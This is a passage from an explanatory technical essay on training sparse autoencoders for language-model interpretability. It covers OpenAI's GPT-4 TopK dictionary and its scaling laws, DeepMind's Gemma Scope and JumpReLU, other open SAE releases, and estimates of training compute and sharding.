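In the match report, the leftover error is (0, 0, 0.1), so the auxiliary loss would pull the selected dead latents towards the legal-language direction. The loss selects only from dead latents, so some of them always receive a gradient. It adds about 10% to the computation needed for training. At large scale, the loss very occasionally produced an invalid number, and the team set it to zero in those cases to keep the run from collapsing.

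The idea closely resembles the ghost gradients that Anthropic had tried and dropped, but OpenAI had more success with it. With either or both measures in place, the number of dead latents in GPT-2 small rose early in training and then generally fell.

In the 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4, 7% of latents were dead. The exact total was 2^24, or 16.8 million, so about 15.6 million latents were alive. That is a third more than the 11.7 million live latents in Anthropic's largest SAE, which had twice as many latents in total.

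The 7% and the 90% come from different models and dictionary sizes, so they are not a before-and-after measurement on GPT-4. The gap between OpenAI's 7% and the 65% on Sonnet is also hard to explain with confidence. The transposed start cannot explain the gap, because Anthropic's April recipe also used one. ReLU with an L1 penalty does not always produce dead latents. OpenAI's baselines generally had few, though the comparisons OpenAI plotted used dictionaries far smaller than Sonnet's largest. The auxiliary loss is the most obvious remaining explanation, but the two projects also differed in how they set initial weights and probably in how long they trained.

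The auxiliary loss helps keep latents active, but it does not ensure that they respond only to relevant text. Gao and colleagues said that many latents, especially in GPT-4, fire too often on text that does not fit their apparent meaning.

### When to stop training

After choosing a training method, a lab must still decide how many latents to train and for how long. Gao and colleagues fitted two kinds of scaling law to guide these decisions, one for a fixed compute budget and another for training until the error stops improving.

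For the first, which they called L(C), they followed Anthropic's approach of finding the best result for each amount of compute. OpenAI tracked only the reconstruction error, whereas Anthropic's loss mixed error with the L1 penalty. If C is compute as a fraction of what OpenAI spent on pretraining GPT-4, the fitted curve is

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

Here L is the normalised reconstruction error. The formula gives 0.31 at one ten-millionth of GPT-4's pretraining compute and 0.24 at a hundred times that amount. Because the exponent is small, halving the part of the error above 0.09 takes about 3,800 times as much compute. The smallest SAEs did not fit the curve.

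Gao and colleagues called this approach "arguably unprincipled" because a lower error doesn't necessarily mean better latents. A lab that follows L(C) spends its compute on whatever lowers the error fastest, which may mean adding latents and stopping training before they have converged.

They therefore also trained SAEs until further training barely reduced the error. The resulting law, L(N), describes the best reconstruction the method can reach with a given number of latents and unlimited compute. In practice, they thought a lab should ideally stop training somewhere between the two budgets.

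The best learning rate for training to convergence, L(N), was about four times smaller than the best rate for a fixed compute budget, L(C). The highest rate at which training still converged fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of latents, so a dictionary 128 times as large needs a rate about 11 times lower. Batch size affected L(C) greatly but L(N) hardly at all, which was convenient for OpenAI. To spread the work over many processors, it used batches of 131,072 tokens in most experiments, compared with the 2,048 or 4,096 that Anthropic recommended.

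On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. On GPT-2 small, the exponent was about 0.6. Larger dictionaries therefore need more data in total but less per latent. Each token activates $k$ latents, so the average latent fires on a fraction $k/n$ of the tokens. With 128 times as many latents, training needs 23 times as many tokens, and the average latent fires on less than a fifth as many. Gao and colleagues pointed out that this cannot continue indefinitely, because the amount of data behind each latent would approach zero. At some dictionary size, the number of tokens needed has to start growing at least about as fast as the number of latents, but that size can't be determined from these fits.

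### The joint law and its floor

The most detailed of OpenAI's laws predicts the error at convergence from both the number of latents and the number active:

$$L(n,k) = \exp(\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n) + \exp(\zeta + \eta \ln k)$$

For GPT-4, the fitted coefficients are α = −0.50, $\beta_k$ = 0.26, $\beta_n$ = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The first exponential shrinks as the number of latents $n$ grows. The second does not depend on $n$, so according to the fit it is a floor that adding latents cannot lower. Extra latents help more when $k$ is larger because γ is negative, and the floor also drops as $k$ rises because η is negative. The law holds only while $k$ is small compared with the width of the activations, since reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches that width.

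With k at 32, ln k is 3.466. The terms without $n$ add up to −0.50 + 0.26 × 3.466 = 0.401, and the exponent on $n$ is −0.017 − 0.042 × 3.466 = −0.163. The law then simplifies to

$$L(n, 32) \approx 1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.20$$

The predicted error is 0.22 + 0.20 = 0.42 for a dictionary of 131,072 latents and 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 for one of 16.8 million, where 0.20 is the floor. Making the dictionary 128 times as large is therefore predicted to cut the error above the floor by a little more than half. The larger dictionary needs about 23 times as many tokens to converge. If compute per token is proportional to the number of latents, each token also takes about 128 times as much compute, so total training compute rises about 3,000-fold.

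The same arithmetic for other values of k gives the following predictions:

| Active latents (k) | Exponent on n | Error at 131,072 latents | Error at 16.8 million latents | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | −0.163 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 128 | −0.221 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 512 | −0.279 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

Raising k lowers the error with much less compute than adding latents does. With 131,072 latents, going from 32 active latents to 128 reduces the predicted error as much as keeping k at 32 and expanding the dictionary to about 2.4 million. Expanding the 16.8-million-latent dictionary to 2.1 billion would take another 3,000-fold increase in compute and only lower the error at k = 32 to 0.24, slightly worse than the original at k = 128. But a sum of 128 latents is harder for a person to read than a sum of 32, and in GPT-2 small the individual latents also became harder to explain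 by simple token patterns as k rose. Comparing reconstruction error between SAEs is therefore of little use unless k is the same.

Gao and colleagues did not expect the SAE's loss to have a floor, but they added one because the curves fitted substantially better with it. A language model's loss has a natural lower limit because text is partly unpredictable, whereas an SAE only has to copy its input, which a large enough dictionary could in principle do perfectly.

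They suspected that activations contain parts with different amounts of structure, down to plain noise. To test how noise behaves, they trained SAEs on random Gaussian vectors with 768 numbers each, the width of GPT-2 small. As the number of latents grew, the error fell with an exponent of −0.04, compared with about −0.26 on real GPT-2 small activations. Using a hundred times as many latents would cut the error by 70% on the real activations but by only 17% on the noise. Halving the error on noise would take about 34 million times as many latents, so the error from such a component looks almost constant over any practical range of sizes.

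If this explanation is right, the floor may include variation that GPT-4 does not use, and an SAE that misses this variation would lose nothing important. But the experiment shows only that noise could produce such a floor. It did not separate GPT-4's activations into noise and signal, and useful structure that SAEs capture poorly could bend the curve in the same way.

The height of the floor is also uncertain. L(C) levels off at 0.09, while the joint law gives 0.20 at k = 32 and 0.16 even at k = 512. If the floor were a fixed property of the activations, two good fits should roughly agree on it. Each floor is therefore safer to read as a fitted parameter for the range tested than as an estimate of how much of GPT-4 an SAE can never capture.

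### More latents or more features?

A falling L(N) curve, meaning that reconstruction loss drops as the autoencoder gets more latents, is consistent with OpenAI's view that GPT-4 represents a vast number of concepts. But the loss could also drop while larger autoencoders learn few new features.

Suppose a model represents something as a position on a circle instead of a strength along one direction. An SAE can only approximate the circle with latents pointing at different angles. With 6 evenly spaced latents and one active at a time, the worst squared error on a circle of radius one is 0.25. It drops to 0.07 with 12 latents and 0.02 with 24. The error keeps falling even though all the latents represent the same feature.

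Anthropic's June 2024 notes describe research by another group that found such circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The group found no other multidimensional features that were easy to interpret. Such features may be rare, or the group's search method may have missed them.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) analysed how features of this kind would affect SAE scaling. It adapted a mathematical model of how a network divides its capacity among tasks and found distinct scaling regimes. In one of them, multidimensional features take up so many latents that the SAE learns far fewer features than it has latents. The paper's discussion of whether SAEs on real language models are in that regime is only preliminary. If the GPT-4 SAE is, its 15.6 million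 live latents could represent far fewer features, and this couldn't be detected from OpenAI's scaling curves alone.

### Larger models need larger dictionaries

OpenAI also had a series of smaller models with the same architecture and training setup as GPT-4, which let Gao and colleagues run an experiment that few outside groups could have. They trained SAEs with k set to 32 on models across the series, with pretraining compute ranging from about a millionth of GPT-4's to GPT-4's own, and compared the error curves.

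On larger models, SAEs needed more latents to reach a given error, and each increase in dictionary size reduced the error less. On GPT-4 at k = 32, the joint law implies that halving the error above the floor takes about 71 times as many latents.

If this result holds beyond GPT-4, an SAE dictionary of the same size will cover each successive model less well, and labs will have to expand their dictionaries to maintain the same coverage. Holding k at 32 may exaggerate the problem, since a larger model might have more features active on each token. Letting k grow with the model would reduce the error but make the descriptions longer and less readable.

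### The run that did not converge

OpenAI trained the 16-million-latent SAE on 40 billion tokens in batches of 131,072 tokens, or about 305,000 steps. The team did not have enough compute to train the SAE to convergence, so it could not include the run in its L(N) series. It plotted the best checkpoint next to the series for comparison.

Gao and colleagues did not estimate how far short the run fell, but their learning-rate experiments allow a rough guess. The largest dictionaries in those experiments had 65,536 latents and took between 2 and 8 billion tokens to converge, depending on the learning rate. If tokens grow as $n^{0.65}$, a dictionary of 16.8 million latents would need about 37 times as many, or 70 to 300 billion. This extrapolates the trend over a 256-fold increase in size, and the experiments may have used GPT-2 small instead of GPT-4, so the estimate is reliable only to an order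 of magnitude at best. It suggests that the run may have stopped well before reaching half the tokens it needed to converge.

The joint law's predicted error of 0.30 at k = 32 therefore applies to a fully trained dictionary of that size, and an SAE that stopped early should do worse. The prediction is also a long extrapolation, because the dictionaries plotted with the joint law all have fewer than a million latents. The unfinished run is not enough to tell whether the extrapolation is sound, because an error above the curve could come from too little training, a law that stops holding at that size, or both.

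OpenAI's announcement described the scaling as "smooth and predictable". The evidence supports that description for dictionaries small enough to train to convergence. The compute law also has support at larger sizes, since its plot extends to dictionaries of ten million latents or more, but the team questioned that law's relevance. The 16-million-latent run trained stably and left only 7% of its latents dead. That share might have fallen with more training, because the number of dead latents in GPT-2 small kept declining after its early peak.

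## Covering every layer of an open model

Anthropic and OpenAI had each concentrated on one layer of a closed model. Google DeepMind instead trained hundreds of smaller dictionaries, which together cover every layer of two open models, and released them as Gemma Scope. The models belong to Gemma 2, which Lieberum and colleagues described in their July 2024 announcement as a "lightweight family of open models". Gemma Scope contains no SAEs for Gemini, Google's flagship at the time, whose weights are closed, so it offers no direct evidence about SAEs on a frontier model.

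### What Gemma Scope contains

Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three sites in each layer: the outputs of the attention heads, the output of the MLP block, and the residual stream after both blocks have added to it. They covered all three sites at two dictionary sizes per model and tried other sizes on the residual stream of selected layers:

| Latents per SAE | Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) | Gemma 2 9B (42 layers) | Training tokens |
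|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | All sites, every layer | All sites, every layer | 4 billion |
| 32,768 | Residual stream, layer 12 | Residual stream, layer 20 | 8 billion |
| 65,536 | All sites, every layer | Residual stream, layer 20 | 8 billion |
| 131,072 | Residual stream, layer 12 | All sites, every layer | 8 billion |
| 262,144 and 524,288 | Residual stream, layer 12 | Residual stream, layer 20 | 8 billion |
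| 1,048,576 | Residual stream, layers 5, 12 and 19 | Residual stream, layers 9, 20 and 31 | 16 billion |

The release also includes residual-stream SAEs for three layers of the 27B model and three layers of the chat version of the 9B model. Altogether, it covers 431 combinations of model, location and size. DeepMind trained SAEs at several levels of sparsity for most of these combinations, bringing the total to more than 2,000 SAEs.

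If one SAE is counted per combination, Gemma Scope has about 34 million latents, almost exactly as many as Anthropic's largest dictionary. But a concept that persists through 20 layers can have a latent in each, and Lieberum and colleagues acknowledged that many of their latents probably overlap, so the number of distinct concepts is likely to be much smaller. At a single location, Anthropic's largest dictionary has 256 times as many latents as the larger of the two SAE sizes that cover every layer of the 9B model.

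DeepMind had too many SAEs to tune each one separately, so it used the same learning rate and a batch size of 4,096 for all of them. The lengths of activations vary by orders of magnitude between locations, and the shared settings worked because the team first rescaled the activations to a mean squared length of one at each location. Anthropic had shuffled activations across its whole dataset, but DeepMind shuffled them in buckets of about a million. The team guessed that a perfect shuffle would make little difference but did not check.

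The largest SAEs may have needed more data. DeepMind trained its SAEs with 1,048,576 latents on twice as many tokens as those with 131,072. OpenAI found that for GPT-4, the tokens needed for convergence grow as the 0.65 power of dictionary size, which would mean almost four times as many tokens for this eightfold increase. But that trend may not apply to a different model and training method, and the smaller dictionaries may have needed fewer than the 8 billion tokens they got.

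### JumpReLU and its learned thresholds

All the Gemma Scope SAEs use JumpReLU, an activation function that Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, adapted for SAEs. Each latent has its own threshold $\theta_i$, which the SAE learns during training. If $z_i$ is the value the encoder computes for latent $i$, then

$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

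The loss penalises the number of active latents directly:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active latents})$$

For the French match report, the encoder computed 3 for French, 2 for sport and 0.1 for legal language. If every threshold is 0.5, JumpReLU leaves the first two values unchanged and sets the third to zero. The squared error is 0.01, the same as with TopK. The penalty adds λ for each active latent, whether its value is 3 or 30, so it does not cause shrinkage as L1 does.

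Unlike TopK, JumpReLU lets the number of active latents vary from token to token. It also compares each latent only with its own threshold, which avoids the partial sort that TopK needs to find the k largest values. One drawback is that researchers normally set λ and learn the average number of active latents only after training, as with an L1 penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested a version of the loss that pushes this average toward a chosen value.

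The effect of λ on the thresholds is easiest to see for a latent that overlaps with no others. Dropping such a latent at strength $a$ adds $a^2$ to the squared error and reduces the sparsity penalty by λ, so keeping it lowers the loss only if $a$ is greater than $\sqrt{\lambda}$. In the middle of the 9B model, a λ of 0.0006 gave SAEs with about 50 active latents per token. The threshold in this simple case would then be 0.024, or about 2.4% of the typical length of an activation after rescaling. Latents in a real dictionary overlap, so their thresholds will differ from this value.

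Earlier researchers had used L1 because a count gives gradient-based training no slope to follow. On a single token, a small change in a threshold usually changes nothing. But over many tokens, raising it switches the latent off wherever its value was only just above the threshold, so the *average* loss changes smoothly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived its slope:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[L]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) \,\big|\, z_i = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i)$$

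The expectation inside the brackets is the increase in reconstruction error when the latent switches off at the threshold, and λ is the resulting reduction in the sparsity penalty. If the error increases by less than λ, the slope is negative and training raises the threshold. The factor $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of tokens at the threshold.

During training, the code estimates this slope from tokens whose values fall in a narrow window around the threshold. DeepMind used a width of 0.001 for every SAE. If the window is too narrow, too few tokens fall inside it to train the thresholds, so the SAE does not become sparse. A window that is too wide biases the estimate and makes the reconstruction worse.

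To compare architectures, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,072 latents at three layers and three sites of Gemma 2 9B. At the same sparsity, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs, and often slightly better. They consistently beat gated SAEs. They also had few dead latents, even without an auxiliary loss like OpenAI's. Five people rated a total of 405 latents and found those from the three architectures about equally interpretable. Like TopK, JumpReLU produced some latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens and tend to be harder to interpret, but these made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or about 80 latents.

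Rajamanoharan and colleagues called JumpReLU "a mild improvement", which fits these results. Its small advantage over TopK is unlikely to explain much of the difference between Gemma Scope and OpenAI's work; coverage and model size matter more.

### How well the SAEs reconstruct Gemma 2

Lieberum and colleagues measured the normalised reconstruction error and the increase in prediction loss on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens each. They plotted both against sparsity instead of giving each SAE a single score, and noted that researchers had not agreed on a reliable measure of SAE quality. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports independent measurements of one of the smaller SAEs, at layer 6 of the 2B model. On Wikipedia text, it had 38 active latents per token and a reconstruction error of 0.23, so it captured about 77% of the variance.

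Gemma Scope's autoencoders had roughly similar reconstruction error on the residual stream, attention output and MLP output, but replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction increased the model's prediction loss the most. Lieberum and colleagues explained that later layers receive all their information from earlier ones through the residual stream, while any single block usually contributes only a small part of it. Anthropic and OpenAI both trained their autoencoders on the residual stream, the most sensitive of the three sites.

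In the middle of the 9B model, reconstruction error rose steeply from near zero over the first few tokens of a passage. For residual-stream SAEs, it then kept rising and levelled off only gradually. OpenAI had used 64-token passages for GPT-4, and this result strengthens the suspicion that short passages make reconstruction look better than it would on ordinary documents.

The second test concerns chat models. Anthropic trained its Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs without any chat transcripts. Lieberum and colleagues applied SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to answers from the chat version. These SAEs increased the prediction loss almost as little as SAEs trained on the chat model's own activations, though the gap in reconstruction error was larger. They suggested that finetuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses existing features and adds some chat-specific ones that matter little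 for predicting the next token.

This is only partly reassuring about Sonnet, because neither set of SAEs was trained on real conversations. DeepMind trained its chat SAEs on ordinary pretraining documents with chat-format markers added around them. The comparison could therefore understate what training on conversations would add.

The SAEs increased prediction loss least on mathematics problems and most on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the SAEs did worst on Europarl because they were trained mostly on English text.

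### One large dictionary or many smaller ones

Gemma Scope's clearest advantage is for tracing a computation across layers, because it provides latents at every layer. With a dictionary for only the middle of Sonnet, a researcher can see that a latent is active and measure its effect on the output, but has no latents for the steps before and after it.

DeepMind also trained a set of *transcoders* for the 2B model. An SAE on an MLP block's output shows what the block produced, but not how the block computed it. A transcoder has a similar structure but learns to predict the block's output from its input. Each latent reads one direction from the input and writes another to the output, so researchers can trace a step of the computation through the block.

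At the same sparsity, these transcoders increased the model's prediction loss more than SAEs on the MLP output did. Earlier research on GPT-2 small had found the opposite. Lieberum and colleagues offered several possible explanations, including that transcoders scale less well and that one of the implementations contained errors.

Researchers have used them anyway to build attribution graphs, which map how latents influence one another and the model's output on a given prompt. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has a language model label the latents in these graphs. *CodeCircuit* (2026) uses such graphs to try to infer whether code that a model has written is correct. To keep the graphs manageable, it skips prompts longer than 550 characters and keeps at most 8,192 latents per graph. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI could build such graphs with the Sonnet or GPT-4 dictionaries,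 and even the labs would have needed dictionaries for more layers.

Even with every layer covered, tracing is not easy, because DeepMind trained each dictionary separately and nothing links a latent in one layer to its counterpart in the next. Lieberum and colleagues listed matching these latents as an open problem. Anthropic's joint dictionary, published later that year, avoids the problem by using the same latents for all layers.

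Gemma Scope also makes results much easier to check. Anyone can run the same SAE on the same model, test a feature's claimed meaning on new text, or see whether a result still holds at a different sparsity. Researchers can also study feature splitting without training their own SAEs, because the release includes a range of dictionary sizes at one layer of each model. Reproducing the training is harder because DeepMind did not release the training text, which *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists as proprietary.

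One very large dictionary is more promising for finding rare concepts, because training a small one uses its limited latents for whatever reduces the loss most, usually common patterns. In an SAE with 131,072 latents and 50 active per token, the average latent fires on about one token in 2,600. In Anthropic's largest SAE, the average live latent fires on fewer than one in 39,000. The million-latent SAEs in Gemma Scope narrow this gap, but only at three layers of each model. They also can't reveal concepts that only models larger than Gemma 2 have learned.

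I think Gemma Scope was the more useful of the two designs for outside researchers in 2024, because most of the open questions were about whether SAEs work as claimed. Answering them requires access and repeated tests more than tens of millions of latents in one place. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of a successor, supports this view. It cites studies of hallucination, hidden knowledge and safer training that used the first release, and mentions flaws that researchers had found in it.

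### Releases from outside the frontier labs

Unlike Gemma Scope, two comparable open releases, Llama Scope and Goodfire's SAEs, came from outside the frontier labs. For Llama Scope, He and colleagues at Fudan trained 256 SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B. These cover the same three sites as Gemma Scope in all 32 layers, plus transcoders, with dictionaries of 32,768 and 131,072 latents for each. The training text, SlimPajama, is public, which makes the work easier to reproduce than Gemma Scope.

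He and colleagues trained with TopK and then converted the SAEs to JumpReLU, so the number of active latents is fixed during training but can vary afterwards. Each converted SAE uses a single threshold for all its latents, whereas Gemma Scope learns a separate threshold for each latent. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) gives thresholds of about 0.33 and 0.36 for the two residual-stream SAEs at layer 15. Model developers have also kept using the every-layer design. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers all layers of seven Qwen models, with up to 131,072 latents per SAE.

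Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, followed Anthropic's design more closely, starting from the lab's April recipe. It worked on a much larger open model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, but covered only one layer. Goodfire's model card lists layer 50 and an average of 121 active latents. The company trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. It did not prominently report the dictionary's size, but Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, has a page for latent number 65,498, so the dictionary has at least about that many.

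In December 2024, Goodfire offered the 70B SAE only through an API. It released the weights in January 2025, along with those of an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, but removed latents it considered harmful. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) reports that Goodfire removed about 3.5% of the latents for the 70B model and 30% for the 8B model, including dead ones. Safety researchers could ask for the full versions. Anyone else who finds no latent for a harmful concept cannot tell whether the SAE never learned one or Goodfire removed it.

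McGrath and colleagues also reported that narrower, sparser SAEs worked better for steering, while wider ones were probably better for classifying text. They gave no measurements, but if they are right, the best dictionary size depends on the task, and a lab that trains only one very large dictionary will have one that suits some uses better than others.

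## Counting the compute

Of the three labs, only Google DeepMind published a total for the compute used for its SAEs. OpenAI gave no total for its GPT-4 run, but it published the dictionary size and the number of training tokens, which are enough for a rough estimate. Anthropic published its dictionary sizes but not the number of training tokens, so estimating its compute takes much more guesswork.

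### The arithmetic of a training run

An SAE with $n$ latents on activations of width $d$ has $nd$ encoder weights and $nd$ decoder weights, or $2nd$ parameters. The biases are too few to matter. For each training token, a straightforward implementation performs six large multiplications, each involving $nd$ pairs of numbers. Two of them run the SAE forwards, through the encoder and then the decoder. The other four compute gradients for the decoder weights, the latents, the encoder weights and the offset that the SAE subtracts from each activation. Every pair takes one multiplication and one addition, so each of the six operations costs $2nd$ FLOP. For $T$ training tokens, the total is

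$$C = 12\,n\,d\,T$$

DeepMind's timings are consistent with this rule. Lieberum and colleagues reported that eight of Google's TPUv3 chips took 45 milliseconds to process one batch for an SAE with 131,072 latents, using about 50.8% of the chips' capacity. The residual stream of Gemma 2 9B is 3,584 numbers wide, so the rule gives 5.6 billion FLOP per token, or $2.3 \times 10^{13}$ for a batch of 4,096 tokens. At their peak speed of 123 trillion FLOP per second each, eight chips could do $4.4 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP in 45 milliseconds. The rule therefore implies 52% utilisation, close to the reported figure.

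At that speed, training one such SAE on 8 billion tokens takes about a day.

### What Gemma Scope took

Lieberum and colleagues wrote that Gemma Scope used over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model from 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. At the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token, that training took about $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, so Gemma Scope used more than $6.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP.

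Applying the $12ndT$ rule to all 431 combinations of model, location and size, with one SAE for each, gives about $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. DeepMind released more than 2,000 SAEs, or almost five per combination. If the sparsity levels are spread evenly across combinations, the total is about $5.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. The published figure is only slightly higher, which suggests that it mainly covers the released SAEs and includes little compute from experiments and abandoned runs.

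This was a lot of compute relative to what Google used to train the models DeepMind was studying. Google trained Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion tokens and the 2B model on 2 trillion, which took about $4.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP altogether by the same six-FLOP rule. Covering every layer of both models with modestly sized dictionaries therefore took around 14% as much compute as training the models.

Training the SAEs also took a lot of storage. DeepMind saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 million gigabytes) of activations, more than 200 times the 100 terabytes that had already made shuffling slow for Anthropic in 2023. Each token is a single integer in a language model's training data, but it becomes 3,584 numbers for an SAE on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B. At the 32-bit precision DeepMind used, those numbers take up 14 kilobytes, so the activations for 8 billion tokens from one site in one layer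 fill about 100 tebibytes.

DeepMind could have avoided the storage by running Gemma 2 again whenever it needed activations. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. Storage also let the team retrain SAEs and try new sparsity levels without planning every run in advance. They noted that regenerating activations makes more sense for a lab that is short of disk space or already knows which settings it wants.

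DeepMind also had to read the data fast enough. Training one SAE on the 9B model without waiting for data required reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk, and DeepMind often trained several SAEs on the same activations. It set up shared servers that read each activation once and passed it to all the training jobs for that site. Jobs ran at different speeds and sometimes crashed, so each recorded the batches it had processed, and the servers could go through the data again for any that fell behind. SAEs therefore did not always see the same data in the same order, which DeepMind accepted in return for the speed.

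### Estimating the GPT-4 run

OpenAI trained its largest dictionary, which has $2^{24}$ latents, on 40 billion tokens. Calculating its parameter count requires the width of GPT-4's residual stream, which OpenAI has never published. If we assume it is the same as GPT-3's, which is 12,288, the SAE has about 410 billion parameters. That is more than twice as many as GPT-3 itself, and nearly twice as many as Gemma Scope has when counting one SAE per combination.

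The $12ndT$ rule then gives $9.9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. But Gao and colleagues wrote special code, known as sparse kernels, that skips most of this arithmetic. After TopK has set all but $k$ latents to zero, the decoder only has to add up $k$ directions. The gradients for the weights and latents likewise involve only those $k$ latents:

| Operation | Every operation dense | With sparse kernels |
|---|---|---|
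| Encoder computes all latents | $2nd$ | $2nd$ |
| Decoder builds the copy | $2nd$ | $2kd$ |
| Gradient for the decoder weights | $2nd$ | $2kd$ |
| Gradient for the latents | $2nd$ | $2kd$ |
| Gradient for the encoder weights | $2nd$ | $2kd$ |
| Gradient for the offset | $2nd$ | $2nd$, but once per batch |
| Total per token | $12nd$ | about $2nd$ |

With 128 active latents, for example, the decoder needs about 3 million FLOP per token instead of 412 billion. The encoder's forward pass stays dense because the SAE must compute every latent to find the largest ones. Gao and colleagues therefore put the theoretical reduction in compute at up to sixfold. In practice, they found that the encoder's forward pass accounted for much of the remaining compute.

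Sparse kernels lower the estimate for the whole run to $1.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. The true figure should be somewhat higher, since the auxiliary loss for dead latents adds about 10% and the kernels save slightly less than they could in theory. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that GPT-4's training took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. By that estimate, the SAE run used between 0.08% and 0.5% as much compute as GPT-4's training.

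Both ends of the range scale directly with the assumed width:

| Assumed width $d$ | Parameters | FLOP with sparse kernels | FLOP if every operation is dense | Share of GPT-4's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 137 billion | $5.5 \times 10^{21}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ | 0.03% to 0.16% |
| 8,192 | 275 billion | $1.1 \times 10^{22}$ | $6.6 \times 10^{22}$ | 0.05% to 0.33% |
| 12,288 | 412 billion | $1.6 \times 10^{22}$ | $9.9 \times 10^{22}$ | 0.08% to 0.49% |
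| 16,384 | 550 billion | $2.2 \times 10^{22}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ | 0.11% to 0.66% |
| 24,576 | 825 billion | $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{23}$ | 0.16% to 0.99% |

The run would have taken less than 1% of GPT-4's training compute, even at twice GPT-3's width and without any savings from sparse kernels. With those savings, it would have used much less compute than Gemma Scope's total at any width in the table. DeepMind's suite of small dictionaries therefore probably took more compute than OpenAI's single large one.

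The possible range of SAE training compute for Claude 3 Sonnet is too wide to be of much use, and nothing that Templeton and colleagues published narrows it. If Sonnet's residual stream were 8,192 numbers wide and every operation were dense, training the SAE with 34 million latents would take $3.3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP per billion tokens. The total would be $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP for the roughly 820 million tokens that Anthropic's April 2024 recipe implies, and $1.3 \times 10^{23}$, nearly 50 times as much, for the 40 billion tokens OpenAI used.

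### Fitting the SAE onto hundreds of processors

A training run that needs few FLOPs can still be hard to carry out. Gao and colleagues said their largest SAEs would not have been feasible without improvements to their training system, and that a naive implementation could be ten times slower at the largest sizes.

The first obstacle is memory. At the assumed width, the 412 billion parameters take up 1.6 terabytes when stored as 32-bit numbers. OpenAI used the Adam optimiser, which keeps two running averages for every parameter, and also kept a smoothed copy of the parameters. All four sets of numbers take up about 6.6 terabytes, which would fill the memory of more than 80 processors with 80 gigabytes each before loading any training data.

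OpenAI divided the largest SAE into 512 parts, or shards. If the division was even, each shard held 32,768 latents, with their encoder and decoder weights. In this arrangement, called tensor sharding, each processor computes its own latents and their contribution to the reconstructed activation. The processors then sum these contributions, so for each token they exchange vectors as wide as the activation, however many latents the SAE has.

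TopK complicates this because the $k$ largest latents can be on any shard, so the processors have to share their best candidates before they can determine which latents stay on. To keep this exchange small, OpenAI limited every shard to a "capacity factor" of 2, which normally means room for twice an even share. The team thought further savings were possible but would require changes to Nvidia's communication library.

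The usual alternatives for a very large model depend on it having many layers. In *pipeline parallelism*, each processor holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the next processor. An SAE has only an encoder and a decoder, so it would be split between two processors, each of which would still hold half the parameters.

Another common method, fully sharded data parallelism, splits every layer's weights across the processors and reassembles a layer only when it is needed. A processor training a hundred-layer model therefore holds only about 1% of the weights in full at any moment. An SAE has just two layers, so each processor would have to hold half the weights, or about 206 billion parameters, which is more than it can fit. Having so few layers also leaves little chance to overlap communication with computation, as a deeper network does when it sends the gradients for one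 layer while computing the next.

OpenAI also used *data parallelism*, in which copies of the SAE process different tokens and then combine their gradients. Lieberum and colleagues found that combining gradients has high overhead for SAEs because every parameter's gradient must be shared. This happens once per step, so larger batches make it less frequent. With batches of 131,072 tokens, OpenAI's run took about 305,000 steps, whereas batches of 4,096 would have required almost 10 million.

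Large batches require a lot of memory. Before TopK selects the largest values, the encoder produces 16.8 million values for each token, or 2.2 trillion for the whole batch. At two bytes each, that is 4.4 terabytes, and Gao and colleagues confirmed that these values took up much of the memory. Averaging over so many tokens can also make gradients very small. Adam divides each update by the typical size of the gradient plus a small constant, so when the gradient is tiny, the constant outweighs that size and distorts the update. OpenAI set the constant to $6.25 \times 10^{-10}$ in many experiments and lowered it further for some of the largest runs.

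OpenAI did not say which processors it used or how many. If it used 512 of Nvidia's A100 processors at 40% of their peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, the run would have taken about three days by the sparse estimate and about 18 days by the dense one. Three days is probably too short, because sparse operations spend much of their time moving data instead of calculating.

### What the estimate leaves out

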